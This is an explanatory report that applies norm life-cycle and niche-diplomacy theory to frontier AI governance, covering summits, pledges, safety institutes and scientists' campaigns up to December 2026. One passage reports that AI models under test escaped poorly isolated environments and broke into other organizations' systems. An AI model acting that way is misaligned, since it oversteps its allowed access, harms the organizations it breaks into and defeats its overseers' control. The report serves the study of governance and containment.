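# Norm life-cycle and niche-diplomacy theories applied to AI governance

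## What do the two theories try to explain about AI governance?

The norm life cycle and niche diplomacy are two theories from international relations. The first describes how a standard of conduct that a few campaigners defend can become one that most states take for granted. The second describes how moderately powerful countries gain influence by focusing their diplomacy on a few issues. Political scientists developed both in the 1990s, with cases such as votes for women, land mines and peacekeeping in mind. Writers on AI have since used them to explain who sets the rules for the most capable models.

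The two theories try to explain why much of the diplomacy about frontier AI models started outside the United States and China, where a few companies build them. Britain held the first AI summit in 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted later ones. In September 2026, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched an appeal for control of frontier models. That November, Barbados, a country of fewer than 300,000 people, co-hosted a summit on AI safety with the United Nations. None of these governments has authority over training runs in California or Hangzhou.

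Events in June 2026 showed how little control most governments have over advanced AI. The Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using the newest models of Anthropic, an American developer, and the company took the models offline to comply. Days later, the G7, the club of large rich democracies, met at Evian in France. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron pleaded with the United States there not to keep the best AI to itself, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for an international forum to set standards for testing. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Barbados that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and that two countries and a limited number of companies had the capacity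 to turn AI into a weapon.

Hosting a summit is cheap, which explains why a state might offer to do it but leaves open why company heads and great powers attend, and whether anybody behaves differently afterwards. Switzerland, the next host, has budgeted six million francs, which Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) calls modest beside earlier editions. That is also a small fraction of what it costs to train a leading model.

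### Terms

A **norm** is a shared standard of proper behaviour for actors of a given kind, whether or not it is law. If five companies follow their lawyers' advice to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, the testing is a habit. It becomes a norm when people, including those at the five companies, would think a sixth company was wrong to skip the tests.

A **frontier developer** is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Which companies qualify changes as models improve, and some cases are unclear. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris company Mistral signed a French declaration on AI safety in November 2026, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It is debatable whether Mistral's models belong in the same class as OpenAI's, and therefore whether France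 hosts a frontier developer.

An **AI safety institute** is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models, whatever its current official name. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their international network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now called a network for the measurement, evaluation and science of advanced AI, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

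A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise that no law requires and no court will enforce. A company that breaks one may lose reputation or customers but faces no other penalty. Nearly every output in the chronology below is a voluntary commitment. Legislation is separate, and the European Union's AI Act, for instance, places legal duties on the developers of large models.

**Middle power** is harder to define, and which states count depends on the definition. Greminger (2026), in *The Agency of Middle Powers in a Fragmented and Polarised World*, finds no single agreed meaning. The oldest approach defines a middle power by capability, as a state with more material resources than a small state and fewer than a great power. Canada and Australia are the textbook cases. Britain and France fit this definition badly because both have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

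Other scholars define middle powers by their behaviour, as states that mediate, build coalitions, promote norms and lead on selected issues. Greminger gives Norway, Qatar, Singapore and Switzerland as examples, and adds that some of them present themselves as small states. Self-image also matters in the literature, where some countries count as middle powers largely because their leaders keep describing them that way. The behavioural definition suits summit hosts, but it risks being circular. If convening makes a state a middle power, then saying that middle powers convened the AI summits explains nothing, because it is true by definition.

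Writers on AI mostly use a third test, position in the AI economy. By this test, a middle power is an advanced or influential state that hosts no frontier developer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) assumes that no such state can match American or Chinese AI on its own. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) counts Britain as a middle power even though Google's AI laboratory has its headquarters in London, because the laboratory's parent company is American. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union. India's population and army are too large for a typical middle power, but it belongs on this list because its government, like the others, depends on foreign models.

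Barbados meets none of these tests for a middle power, except perhaps behaviour if that test is read loosely. Its role shows that the UN can give a platform to a state of any size.

### The two theories in brief

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out the norm life cycle in a 1998 article, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. They argue that people follow a norm for different reasons as it spreads. Early adopters need persuading, later ones join to look respectable, and in the end people comply out of habit. If that holds for AI, a declaration without enforcement can still matter, since it may move a standard closer to the point where refusing it becomes embarrassing.

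Niche diplomacy comes from Australian and Canadian debates about what countries of their size could achieve. Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal developed the underlying account of middle-power leadership in *Relocating Middle Powers* (1993), and Cooper later edited a volume on niche diplomacy. They argued that a state that cannot lead on everything can still lead on a few issues, where its technical skill, energy and reputation for fairness make up for its lack of force. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that such a state will offer expertise and a meeting place and leave coercion to others.

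Niche diplomacy tries to explain why these particular states took the initiative on AI governance, while the norm life cycle tries to explain what happens to the standards they promote. A country can therefore host a successful summit to promote a norm that soon loses support. Both theories mainly treat states as the actors that follow or reject norms, but in AI governance the conduct of companies matters most.

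### Chronology, November 2023 to December 2026

The regular summits are the main events in the record. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, treat them as a distinct forum with real early achievements, but describe the sequence as improvised and in need of a more formal structure. AWP's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) counts four so far, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Other meetings and appeals have developed around the summits, most frequently in the autumn of 2026.

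| Date | Event | Host or convener | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | General declaration by governments |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and United Kingdom | Declaration by governments; safety commitments by companies |
| November 2024 | First meeting of the network of AI safety institutes, San Francisco | United States | Mission statement and joint technical work |
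| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | France, with India as co-chair | General declaration by governments |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | General declaration by governments |
| July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | United Nations | Discussion among member states and other participants |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway | Political appeal by national leaders |
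| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | United States | Voluntary pledge by six companies |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | France | Joint voluntary pledge by states, companies and civil-society groups |
| 23 November 2026 | Special Summit on AI Safety, Bridgetown | Barbados and United Nations | Call to action by the hosts |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | AI summit, Geneva | Switzerland | Joint declaration (intended) |

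The United States convened two of the ten events that have taken place, and China none. This count slightly overstates the role of states without frontier developers, because it omits other US and Chinese activity. China runs an annual AI conference in Shanghai, where in 2025 it proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. The two countries have also set up an AI hotline, according to a headline in Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. But the table also omits many meetings convened by states without frontier developers, because they were too informal. In September 2026, for example, King Charles invited the heads of the major AI companies to discuss whether they needed a shared set of principles, according to Reuters' *King Charles to host AI leaders after dire warnings from researchers* (2026).

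As of 4 December 2026, Geneva is the next planned summit in the main series. AWP reports that the Swiss government wants the ministers responsible for AI to attend instead of heads of state, because it hopes for more concrete talks. It also wants to advertise Switzerland to AI companies, and the minister in charge, Albert Rösti, favours as little regulation as possible. Some members of parliament are pushing for more. In Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Gerhard Andrey asks for an international basis for handling extreme risks and says that the government now backs a cross-party motion for a more ambitious meeting. Blick reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Japan also wants to host, and France supports it, according to a note from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). This interest in hosting is evidence that governments expect to gain something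 from it, though the gain may have little to do with safety.

### Four facts to explain

**Governments quickly agreed to general declarations.** At Bletchley, the first meeting of its kind, the United States, China and the European Union signed a text that referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced models. Interest in broad statements has continued. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 UN General Assembly, against three in 2017. Leaders from twenty states supported the September appeal on its first day. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which declares that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. Most of the signatories have no domestic frontier developer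 to restrain, so this declaration required little of them, and their quick assent is weak evidence of conviction.

**Governments quickly copied one another's AI safety institutes.** Britain and the United States both announced one in the week of the Bletchley summit. A year later in San Francisco, nine governments and the European Commission launched a network of these institutes. Founding an institute takes money and scarce technical staff, so it is harder to dismiss than signing a declaration. It is also harder to explain, because several of the states that founded one had no frontier model of their own to test.

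**Agreement on safety then broke down.** The Paris summit in February 2025 had a wider subject, which the title of the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) gives as sustainable and inclusive AI for people and the planet. Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The two countries had opposite objections. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the declaration contained too little on national security.

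Safety returned to the agenda in the autumn of 2026, but among a narrower group. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain and France as absent from the September appeal at its launch. France then produced its own Paris Call. The American treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan joined the talks, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed that day. More states signed in the following weeks. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had made any promise on the Bridgetown appeal. There is therefore no longer, as there was in 2023, a joint position on safety that includes the United States and China, where the developers are.

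**The concrete pledges on how to build and release models came from companies.** Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with concrete commitments from both governments and industry. At Seoul in 2024, developers promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to hold back any model they could not keep below them. In the Paris Call, ABC Color reports, developers undertook to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and build mechanisms for shutting them down. Governments at the same meeting also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm. Specific pledges are not necessarily demanding, and Stanciuc quotes the French safety group CeSIA as saying that the Paris Call lacks teeth.

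Still, the companies' commitments are clearly more precise than the national leaders' appeal. On 3 December 2026 the companies in the White House Accord met American officials and accepted deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The national leaders who signed the September appeal asked UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution, but set no date.

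## How does the norm life cycle say that a norm spreads?

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) builds the norm life cycle from existing research in political science, law, economics and sociology. It divides the cycle into three stages, emergence, cascade and internalization, with a tipping point between the first two that many norms never reach. Motives change from stage to stage, so an explanation that fits the first stage may be wrong for the last.

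"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" takes most of its examples from women's suffrage and the laws of war. Governments had no obvious interest in promoting women's suffrage, so its spread is hard to explain without norms. The laws of war are a hard case for the theory because national security is where one would least expect a norm to restrain a state.

Researchers need to identify a norm before they can study how it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of it in the reasons people give for their actions. In the 1990s, for example, the United States kept land mines in South Korea but repeatedly explained why it had to, which would have been unnecessary if nobody thought the mines were wrong. This evidence is separate from compliance, so using it avoids the circularity of inferring a norm from compliance and then claiming that the norm caused it.

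### Emergence

Norms start with norm entrepreneurs, the people or groups who campaign for a new standard. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards helped found what became the Red Cross. Commanders at the time treated captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

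Finnemore and Sikkink think it is very difficult to explain norm entrepreneurs without empathy, altruism or belief in an idea. Campaigners often suffer for what they do. Suffragettes went on hunger strike, broke the windows of government buildings and refused to pay taxes, partly because they had to break existing norms of proper behavior to challenge them. Many norm entrepreneurs also act from self-interest, but they have come to understand their interests differently. Suffragists had to persuade most women, as well as men, that women would benefit from the vote.

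The main mechanism at this stage is persuasion. Entrepreneurs choose words that make people see a familiar practice differently, which social scientists call framing. Finnemore and Sikkink use the term "strategic social construction" for cases where campaigners carefully calculate how to change what other people want. They also admit that political science has no good theory of why some attempts at persuasion work and others fail, which is a serious gap because the whole first stage depends on persuasion.

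Entrepreneurs also need an organizational platform. Some build their own, such as Greenpeace, while others work through an existing organization whose own purposes affect the norms it promotes. At the World Bank, for example, economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. Platforms also differ in power. The World Bank has money that poor states need, whereas a network of campaigners facing a powerful state can only persuade.

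In most cases, entrepreneurs then need governments to endorse the norm and write it into international rules, which clarify what counts as a violation. Finnemore and Sikkink focus on states, but they mention in a footnote that environmental activists sometimes lobby companies directly, as in a campaign against McDonald's foam sandwich boxes.

### The tipping point

Before the tipping point, governments adopt a norm mainly because their own citizens press them to, but afterwards they adopt it even without that pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink rely on a statistical study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, who placed this change around 1930 for women's suffrage. Until then, no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from a domestic movement. Twenty countries adopted women's suffrage in the 82 years after the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, an early American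 meeting on women's rights. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, roughly ten times the earlier rate. Some of the acceleration may come from newly independent countries, which could include women's suffrage in their first constitutions.

Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody can predict exactly how many states it takes to tip a norm, but they propose two tentative tests. The simpler one is that norms rarely tip before about a third of all states have adopted them. The twenty states with women's suffrage in 1930 were about a third of all states at the time. By May 1997 about 60 states, again roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and that December the number reached 124. Finnemore and Sikkink write that these 124 states "ratified" the Ottawa land mine treaty that month, but the treaty only opened for signature then and came into force in 1999, so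 the figure must refer to signatures. A third of today's 193 UN members would be about 64.

The wording "rarely before" makes a third of states a minimum, so a norm could pass it and still stall. Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that, where a treaty exists, the number of ratifications it needs to enter into force may be a useful proxy for the critical mass. In their own example, the land mine treaty, that number was 40, which is little more than a fifth of the world's states rather than a third.

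Their other test is whether critical states have adopted the norm. A state is critical if the norm's practical goal would be compromised without its support. Britain and France both produced land mines, so their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 mattered more than the support of a country without mines. A state can also be critical because of its moral stature. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela influenced other governments, especially in Africa.

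Finnemore and Sikkink add that critical states need not be unanimous, since the United States refused to support the mine treaty and the norm spread anyway. They do not say how many critical states can stay out, which makes the test hard to fail. The number probably depends on the norm. Each country that gives up land mines makes some fields safer, whatever the others do, but a single developer that doesn't follow a norm on dangerous AI models might be enough to cause the harm the norm is meant to prevent.

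### Cascade and internalization

After the tipping point, states that have adopted the norm, international organizations and campaign networks put pressure on the remaining states. Finnemore and Sikkink call this socialization. It includes diplomatic praise and censure, backed by material rewards and sanctions. For example, after governments signed the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers, collected reports of violations and publicized them.

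States give in to this pressure for three main reasons. They want legitimacy, because citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it, and a bad reputation abroad may make it harder to govern at home. They want to conform, to show that they belong to a group such as the liberal democracies. Their leaders also want self-esteem and the esteem of others. The evidence for conformity and esteem comes mostly from psychological research on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that generalizing from individuals to states is difficult.

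The material rewards and sanctions make the theory harder to test. If a state joins after facing both criticism and threats to its trade, researchers can't easily tell whether it cared about its reputation or its exports.

A norm is internalized when people follow it almost automatically, without considering the alternatives, so they have little deliberate motive for complying. Few people now debate whether women should vote or whether armies should spare medics. Professions, bureaucracies and courts bring this about through training and habit. Professional training teaches doctors to value life above all else and soldiers to sacrifice it for certain goals. When members of a profession staff a government agency, its policies come to reflect what they learned. Repeated cooperation can have a similar effect, as in the old argument that joint technical work would gradually make Europeans trust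 one another.

### What helps a norm spread

Finnemore and Sikkink collect several conditions from other scholars and offer them as hypotheses for future research.

According to the norm life cycle, states are most receptive to a new norm when they need legitimacy, either because their leaders' authority is in doubt at home or because they are insecure about their standing abroad. Amy Gurowitz argued that Japan was more open than Germany to international refugee norms because Japan was less sure of its position as a political leader. The need for legitimacy may matter for middle powers, which have status to gain.

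**Prominence.** Norms spread more easily from states that others regard as successful. Almost all the early leaders on women's suffrage were Western, but they were not the most powerful Western states. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted it first, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later.

**Clarity and content.** Norms should spread more easily when they are clear and specific, rather than vague or complex, and when they claim to be good for everyone everywhere. Margaret Keck and Sikkink argue that norms spread especially well when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, particularly if the chain from cause to harm is short, or when they promote legal equality of opportunity. This would explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a temperance campaign, run by many of the same people, failed. Norms against smoking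 also grew stronger once people learned that it harmed bystanders. Richard Price doubts that content alone determines which norms spread, because chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet only they became the subject of such a prohibition.

**Fit with existing norms.** The ban on chemical weapons benefited from an older ban on poison. Campaigners usually have to link a new norm to an accepted one themselves, which is called grafting. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress while the name reminded people of male circumcision, which many people value. They gained support when they called the practice mutilation and presented it as violence against women.

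Historical timing affects how a norm spreads. Wars and depressions discredit ideas that people associate with defeat or failure, which leaves room for new ones. Finnemore and Sikkink also suspect that norms now spread faster because communications have improved and there are more international organizations. Women's suffrage took eighty years to emerge and another forty to cascade, while the norm against violence towards women went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty.

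Analysts risk explaining every success after the fact, because a list of conditions this long will usually contain one that fits. The conditions can also conflict. For example, a vague norm may fit more easily with what states already believe, but it gives them less to comply with.

### Why a cascade can depend on one actor

Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars had evidence of tipping points but no theory of why they occur. Granovetter's sociological model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) offers one possible mechanism. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. Until that many have acted, the drawbacks of acting outweigh the benefits for that person.

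Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without any encouragement. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. A newspaper would probably describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

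The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r. Sudden jumps also occur with more natural sets of thresholds. Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only how widely they spread around it. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six as the standard deviation grew. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100.

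If we replace rioting with adopting a norm, the model implies that a list of signatories can mislead. A declaration that stalls after a few signatures may have had many governments ready to sign if slightly more had gone before them, and a popular declaration may include many governments that signed only because others had. The model also implies that one sponsor can make a large difference. In the stalled crowd, one more person willing to act unprompted would set off both people with threshold 2, and the cascade would then run to the end.

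When Granovetter simulated people who gave more weight to friends than to strangers, the cascade of 100 people usually broke down, and the most common result was a single rioter. But the simple model may exaggerate how fragile cascades are. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. Governments also sometimes sign for reasons unrelated to who else has signed, and a few such decisions could keep a cascade going despite a gap in the thresholds.

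People in Granovetter's crowd join the riot when enough others have joined, without changing their minds about whether rioting is right. Their thresholds stay fixed, and only the number of other rioters changes. Socialization, as Finnemore and Sikkink use the term, is supposed to change what states regard as proper. A rapid run of adoptions can therefore look just like a norm cascade even if the adopters share no norm.

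### An experiment with committed minorities

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, produced tipping points under controlled conditions. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they randomly paired the members of a group and showed each pair a picture of a face. Each partner then proposed a name for the face. Partners earned money if they proposed the same name and lost money if they did not. Participants saw only the choices made in their own pair.

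Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, people working for them who pushed a different name. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the total, and by the last round only 6% of the other members, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other members switched in every group. In one matched pair, the group where the new name spread had only one more confederate than the group where it failed.

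This 25% consists of people who were committed to the new name from the start, whereas the third includes every state that has adopted a norm, even one whose next government may abandon it. The 25% therefore doesn't confirm the one-third test.

The experiment also differs from international politics in important ways. The subjects had no reason to prefer one name to another as long as they matched their partner. But norms usually require somebody to give something up, and a state may do best if everyone else complies while it does not. Centola and colleagues also used a fully connected network, in which anyone could meet anyone else and all members had equal power. States deal more with some countries than with others, and a few have far more power than the rest. The subjects also did not know how large their group was, whereas governments can read the list of signatories.

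Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the necessary minority grows when people remember more of their past encounters, and estimates in earlier studies ranged from 10% to 40%. The experiment is good evidence that a small increase in committed support can overturn an established convention when people mainly want to coordinate, but we cannot infer from it how many states must support a costly norm before it spreads.

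### How later scholars revised the model

Much of the later work disputes the idea that campaigners hand states a finished norm. Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, argues that early research on norms paid too much attention to the people promoting them and too little to the people they were trying to persuade. He uses "localization" to mean that local actors rebuild a foreign idea until it fits their own beliefs and practices. The concept comes from histories of Southeast Asia, where rulers borrowed Indian ideas that strengthened their authority and trimmed those ideas to suit existing institutions.

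Acharya compares two proposals put to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, in the 1990s. One was to create a security institution for the wider Asia-Pacific region, based on the idea of "common security" from Cold War Europe. The other was to loosen ASEAN's rule against interfering in its members' internal affairs. ASEAN reworked the security idea and built a new regional institution around it, but the attempt to loosen the noninterference rule produced only a few weak policy instruments. Acharya argues that local leaders could fit the security proposal to their existing norms and use it to make their own institutions more appealing, but could not do this with the proposal on noninterference.

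This is a problem for counting adopters, because sixty states may adopt a norm under the same name and mean different things by it. Finnemore and Sikkink recognize that domestic beliefs filter international norms, but they expect this influence to lessen considerably once international institutions have taken up the norm. Acharya's work gives reason to doubt that the influence will lessen in this way.

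The content of a norm can also change over time. Krook and True (2012), in *Rethinking the life cycles of international norms*, object that the usual models treat adoption as a process but the norm itself as fixed. They trace two gender equality norms, one for balanced numbers of women and men in decision-making and one for considering gender in all policy (gender mainstreaming). The two came from separate areas of policy, briefly converged in the mid-1990s and then diverged, often in tension. Krook and True therefore describe norms themselves as processes, which implies that states adopting a norm ten years apart may not have accepted the same thing.

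Antje Wiener's theory of contestation concerns the disputes that drive such changes. In the three-stage model, open argument happens mainly while a norm is emerging and dies down as the norm settles. Wiener treats argument as a normal part of a norm's life, because people work out what a norm requires, and whether they accept it, by disputing it. In *Everyone wants (a) peace*, True and Wiener (2019) examine both rhetoric and practice on women, peace and security, a UN agenda that most governments claim to support.

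Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes about how a norm applies from disputes about whether it is valid. Disputes about validity are more dangerous to the norm. Two governments that disagree over whether an interrogation method counts as torture may both accept the ban on torture, but a government that openly defends torture rejects the ban.

Some opponents are also as well organized as the campaigners, but the life cycle mostly presents them as states that have not yet adopted the norm and that others will socialize in time. Alan Bloomfield introduced the term "norm antipreneur" for actors who defend the existing order against a new norm. They often have an advantage because existing rules already reflect their position and they may only need to block a decision. Other opponents try to undo existing norms. In *International Affairs*, Sanders describes an increasingly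 well-organized coalition of conservative states and private groups that works to limit and roll back women's rights in UN treaties and declarations. Such opponents have their own platforms and strategies, so a norm's slow progress may come as much from their skill as from its supporters' weakness.

Finally, norms can decay. The original model ends with internalization, although Finnemore and Sikkink accept that new norms may later compete with established ones. Ryder McKeown used the American debate on torture after 2001 to argue that even a deeply established norm can regress when a powerful state reinterprets it and then defends practices it used to condemn. Granovetter's threshold model also allows for decay through a "reverse bandwagon", in which some people's departure leads others to leave.

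### What would count for and against each stage

The revisions describe real norms better than the original model, but they also make the theory harder to refute. If a dispute can either strengthen or weaken a norm, a supporter of the theory can fit almost any dispute into it afterwards. It helps to decide in advance which observations would count for or against the theory.

| Stage | Evidence for the model | Evidence against it |
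|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Campaigners promote the norm before governments do, and governments change position after hearing their arguments | Governments already wanted the policy, and campaigners joined later or made no difference |
| Tipping point | Adoption speeds up after about a third of states, including critical ones, have joined, and new adopters face little domestic pressure | Adoption continues at the same pace or stalls after a third, or later adopters still act only under domestic pressure |
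| Cascade | Late adopters cite other states' example or their own reputation, and holdouts feel obliged to explain themselves | Late adopters join for money, market access or protection, and holdouts see no need for excuses |
| Internalization | Officials and professionals comply when it is costly and nobody is checking, and governments of different parties keep the norm | Compliance ends when inspections, payments or a sponsor's attention end |

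Rapid adoption is weak evidence for a cascade, because many states may adopt the same policy within a year after one disaster frightens them all or a great power demands it. If reputation was the motive, the states that care most about their standing should join early, and criticism should lead holdouts to join even when nobody offers them anything. If a leading state withdraws and its allies leave as well, they were probably following that state rather than the norm.

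Internalization is harder to observe, because people seldom discuss either a norm they take for granted or a promise they have forgotten. Reactions to a violation can help distinguish the two. When someone breaks an internalized norm, colleagues object without being told to and the violator denies the act or claims an exception, whereas hardly anyone notices a breach of a forgotten promise.

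## Who campaigned for frontier AI norms, and through which organizations?

The campaigners for frontier AI norms were mostly AI researchers and a few small charities, who then worked through organizations that governments had created. This broadly fits the emergence stage of the norm life cycle. It is less clear who persuaded whom, because heads of the companies that the campaigners wanted to restrain also signed one of the campaigners' statements.

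### The scientists and their letters

The best-known campaigners are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, according to Jackson's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* (2025). Both men warned about the technology that made them famous, which looks more like conviction than self-interest.

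In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk signed, but the leading laboratories did not pause. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another American charity, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The statement was an example of grafting, because it attached a disputed risk to two that governments already accepted a duty to control. It also called for no specific action, which made it easy for company heads to sign.

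Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted that sentence in a speech in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. In March his government had published a white paper that favoured light regulation, so he seems to have changed his emphasis after the campaign began. But he had also met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in May, and they may have influenced him as much as the scientists did. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used similar language in September 2026, when he named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, with climate change and inequality, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

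The campaigners' later demands were harder to accept. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, but did not specify what the red lines should be. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed but their chief executives did not. Jackson says the crucial difference from the 2023 texts was the demand for binding rules. By early December 2026, none of the summits or appeals in the chronology had produced such an agreement.

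Transformer had expected little from the red lines appeal because of American opposition. In its AI plan, the Trump administration criticized international efforts that promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. The administration was acting as a norm antipreneur, defending developers' existing freedom against a new restriction.

On 13 October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and other scientists published a more technical letter after several incidents in which AI models under test had escaped poorly isolated environments and broken into other organizations' systems. The letter had 463 signatories from 34 countries, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The signatories asked developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks off outside networks by default ("air-gapping"). They also called for an international body to set standards for connecting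 such models more safely and to keep a register of containment failures. Developers would have to report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

If Finnemore and Sikkink are right that clear, specific norms spread more easily, these demands should do better than the red lines. Observers can check whether a laboratory has disconnected a model, but not whether it treats extinction as a priority. The scientists did not convince everyone they needed. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and that he attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures rather than existential risk. Better containment would be a sensible response to engineering failures too. Another obstacle was that Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief,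 had said a few days earlier that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

### How independent testing reached a leaders' appeal

The proposal that outsiders test frontier models before release is fairly well documented. In the March 2023 pause letter, the signatories asked laboratories to develop shared safety protocols that "independent outside experts" would audit. They partly built on company statements, quoting OpenAI's remark that independent review might become important before future training runs.

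In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts. On 30 October the G7 governments put independent external testing into a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The idea had taken only seven months to move from the open letter into an intergovernmental text.

At Bletchley two days later, all 28 invited participants, including China, signed a general declaration that gave developers particular responsibility for safety. The most specific part of the norm, a government role in testing models before and after release, had narrower support from the start. Velasco and colleagues describe a smaller leaders' session the next day, where leading companies and a group of governments that did not include China accepted that role in an additional statement on safety testing.

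The Seoul summit in May 2024 extended the norm to more companies but did not make it stricter in every respect. The sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu and two from the United Arab Emirates, made a new promise on risk thresholds and agreed to take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) finds these commitments less specific than the White House promises on matters such as red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Brookings also notes that the American AI safety institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that year, which gave government testers a way to access the models.

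Finland and Norway led an appeal on 21 September 2026 that restated the idea in stronger words. The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks, according to Asianet Newsable. "Mandatory" was a real change from Seoul, but the leaders addressed the request to companies and did not promise to pass laws that would compel them.

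| Date | Text | What it added on testing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter by researchers and others | Independent experts audit safety protocols |
| July 2023 | Promises by seven companies to the White House | Internal and outside tests before release |
| October 2023 | G7 code of conduct | Governments endorse external testing |
| November 2023 | Bletchley leaders' statement | Governments take a role in testing |
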